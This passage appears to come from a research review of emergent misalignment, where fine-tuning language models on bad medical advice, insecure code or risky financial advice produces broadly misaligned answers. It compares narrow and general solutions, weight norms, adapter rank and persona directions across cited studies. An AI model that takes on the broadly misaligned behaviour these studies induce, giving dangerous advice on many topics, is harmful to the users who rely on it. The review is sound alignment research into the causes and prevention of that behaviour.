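where y is at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, this changes the direction but not the norm, and ε = 0.1 turns the parameters by about 6 degrees. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose by more than the general solution's, for the steering vector and both adapters.

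Finally, they started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The steering vector and the adapters all returned to the general solution. The narrow solution is therefore probably either not a separate minimum of the ordinary loss or too shallow a one to hold the weights in place. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports something similar even with a constraint still applied. Its method blocks selected internal features, which prevents broad misalignment for one pass through the data but not when training continues for longer.

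The difference in loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained to minimise two terms will generally do worse on the first than a model trained on that term alone. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty can prevent a model from learning tasks that depart far from its original behaviour. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty that doesn't rule out the general solution, and measure how much the medical loss rises.

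### How training could favour the smaller norm

Suppose a unit of weight along the general direction raises the logit of a bad answer by 3, while a unit along the narrow direction raises it by 1. Raising the logit by 6 then takes a norm of 2 using only the general direction, or 6 using only the narrow one. Gradient descent from zero moves the two weights in proportion to their effects, so they reach 1.8 and 0.6, and the general direction supplies 90% of the increase. Adam moves both weights in steps of about the same size, so both reach 1.5, and the general direction still supplies 75%.

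This preference arises because training starts from zero and the general direction has more effect per unit of weight, so it requires no penalty on the norm. Margin maximisation would favour the same direction if training continued long after the model had fitted its data. Weight decay probably contributes little, because fine-tuning is short. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, it removes only 0.1% of a weight in 1,000 steps. In grokking, by contrast, weight decay acts over thousands of steps at a much higher learning rate, so it can replace one solution with another.

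Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) show in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* that penalising the squared norms of the adapter matrices A and B amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of their product. As in the two-circuit example of grokking, the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the update rather than its square, which favours updates of low rank. When they fine-tuned a model to classify film reviews, raising the penalty's strength from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the rank of the best update from 107 to 3.

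They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the loss, training settles either at the best solution or at a worse one with high rank and a large norm. Starting from zero makes the second outcome unlikely. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the best solution is broad or narrow.

### Is the norm the cause?

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the reason for such broad generalisation is still contested. The general solution has a lower loss, greater stability and a smaller norm all at once, so Soligo and colleagues' comparisons can't show which of these matters. All three could follow from something the model learned earlier. If the model already has a strong internal feature for bad behaviour, a small change to the weights is enough to activate that feature.

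Two other findings in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) support this. The general solution changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one did, even on medical questions. The paper also argues that the general solution has more influence on text of the kind used in pretraining.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a feature before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the resulting internal vectors had similar directions across four unrelated fields, with an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Removing these directions from the internal vectors throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned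 answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones made no difference.

But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so Nadaf's experiment doesn't show that blocking the broad solution leads to a narrow one. Nadaf also extracted the directions from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so they may not have come from pretraining.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested the role of the norm more directly. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, which produced almost no broad misalignment. They then added a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights to see whether a smaller update would produce the broad solution.

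Misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every strength of the norm penalty. As the penalty rose, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, so the strongest penalty prevented the model from learning the task. The experiment, which used one seed per setting, suggests that a small norm isn't sufficient for broad misalignment, but doesn't show whether a small norm contributes where broad misalignment does occur.

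A more promising predictor was how fast the training loss changed when they moved the model's internal vectors along a direction associated with misaligned answers. They measured this slope after training all the weights on each of four datasets:

| Training data | Size of the loss slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
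| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The four datasets fall in the same order in both columns, but that would happen by chance one time in 24. The slopes also come from models that had finished training, so they may partly reflect the misalignment they are meant to predict.

### The cost of a condition

A member of Soligo's team has proposed that the narrow solution has a higher loss because it requires the model to decide whether each question is medical, and even rare confident mistakes add a lot to cross-entropy loss. Suppose the general solution always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. The narrow solution gives it a probability of 0.7 on 95% of the questions, but misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical and gives it 0.001. Its average loss is then 0.68, although its loss is lower than the general solution's on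 95% of the questions.

Restricting bad answers to medical questions can raise the loss even if the model never misclassifies a question outright. One objection is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and could treat every doubtful case as medical with little effect on the loss and none on their political opinions. But a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that is 95% sure it is medical should hedge. If the model would otherwise give the bad answer a probability of 0.9, hedging lowers this to about 0.86 and raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.16.

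Comparing the two solutions' losses on each question would test this explanation. The narrow solution should do worst on the questions that look least medical. Even if it does, the explanation concerns only the loss and would still hold if both solutions had the same norm.

### Looking for other solutions

If training could reach a narrow solution without a penalty, the preference for the broad one might depend on ordinary training settings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly lowered the rate and raised it again. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other topics than the other.

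With 24 test questions, such a run could score up to 19 points better on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, the largest advantage was about 1 to 4 points, so most of the apparent difference was noise. Runs with lower training loss generally behaved worse.

Soligo and colleagues' account predicts this result, because a schedule changes how fast the weights move but not which solution has the lower loss. The result doesn't rule out narrow solutions, and all the runs may have reached the same solution.

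The order in which models learn is harder to reconcile with the efficiency argument. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent broad misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. By the time the misalignment appeared, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. If the general solution were the easiest way to lower the loss, one would expect models to learn it first.

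The results from training on bad medical advice fit the argument better. All 12 models became misaligned, so early that no saved checkpoint had learned 90% of the task while still behaving normally. The models trained on code might also have learned the general direction early, but with too small a norm to show in their behaviour, as in Soligo and colleagues' weakly penalised models. Scaling up adapters saved early in training would test this.

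Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the phenomenon is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice caused broad misalignment, but 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and further risky advice didn't bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were similar in length, further training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

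They also didn't find a consistent link between misalignment and sudden turns in the adapter's direction, which earlier work had reported. Their results cast doubt on claims that misalignment starts suddenly and is easy to reverse, but they didn't compare broad and narrow solutions. Answer length is a smaller concern for Soligo and colleagues' comparison, because GPT-4o had made the penalty examples as similar in structure as possible to the medical ones.

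### Are low-rank adapters responsible?

A low-rank adapter may have too little capacity to learn a new skill separately, so it would have to amplify a personality the model can already imitate. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tested this idea for the research organisation FAR AI by training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code with 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512, using three seeds for each. He expected very small adapters to learn too little to cause misalignment, and very large ones to learn the narrow skill.

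Misalignment did peak at a rank of about 50, but the rate was only about 2%, and most of it came from two questions. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts none.

Drake and Eberstadt found a clearer trend in the general-purpose version of the model, where misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64, and 0.3% when all the weights were trained. But the rate was highest at rank 1, where Cundy's hypothesis predicts little misalignment, and the trend didn't appear in versions with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

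Low-rank adapters can't be the whole explanation, because training all the weights on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the outcome depends on the method's capacity and how close the training task is to broad misalignment. A narrow solution for insecure code may then require a large norm because it needs changes in many independent directions, which a rank-1 adapter can't make at any norm.

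In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to questions whose internal vectors were further from the training data's average. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also dispute that there is a single general direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those learned from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

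The solution that Soligo and colleagues call general may therefore generalise mainly to questions that resemble requests for advice. On this reading, the narrow solution needs more norm because it must separate medical questions from others that the model represents similarly.
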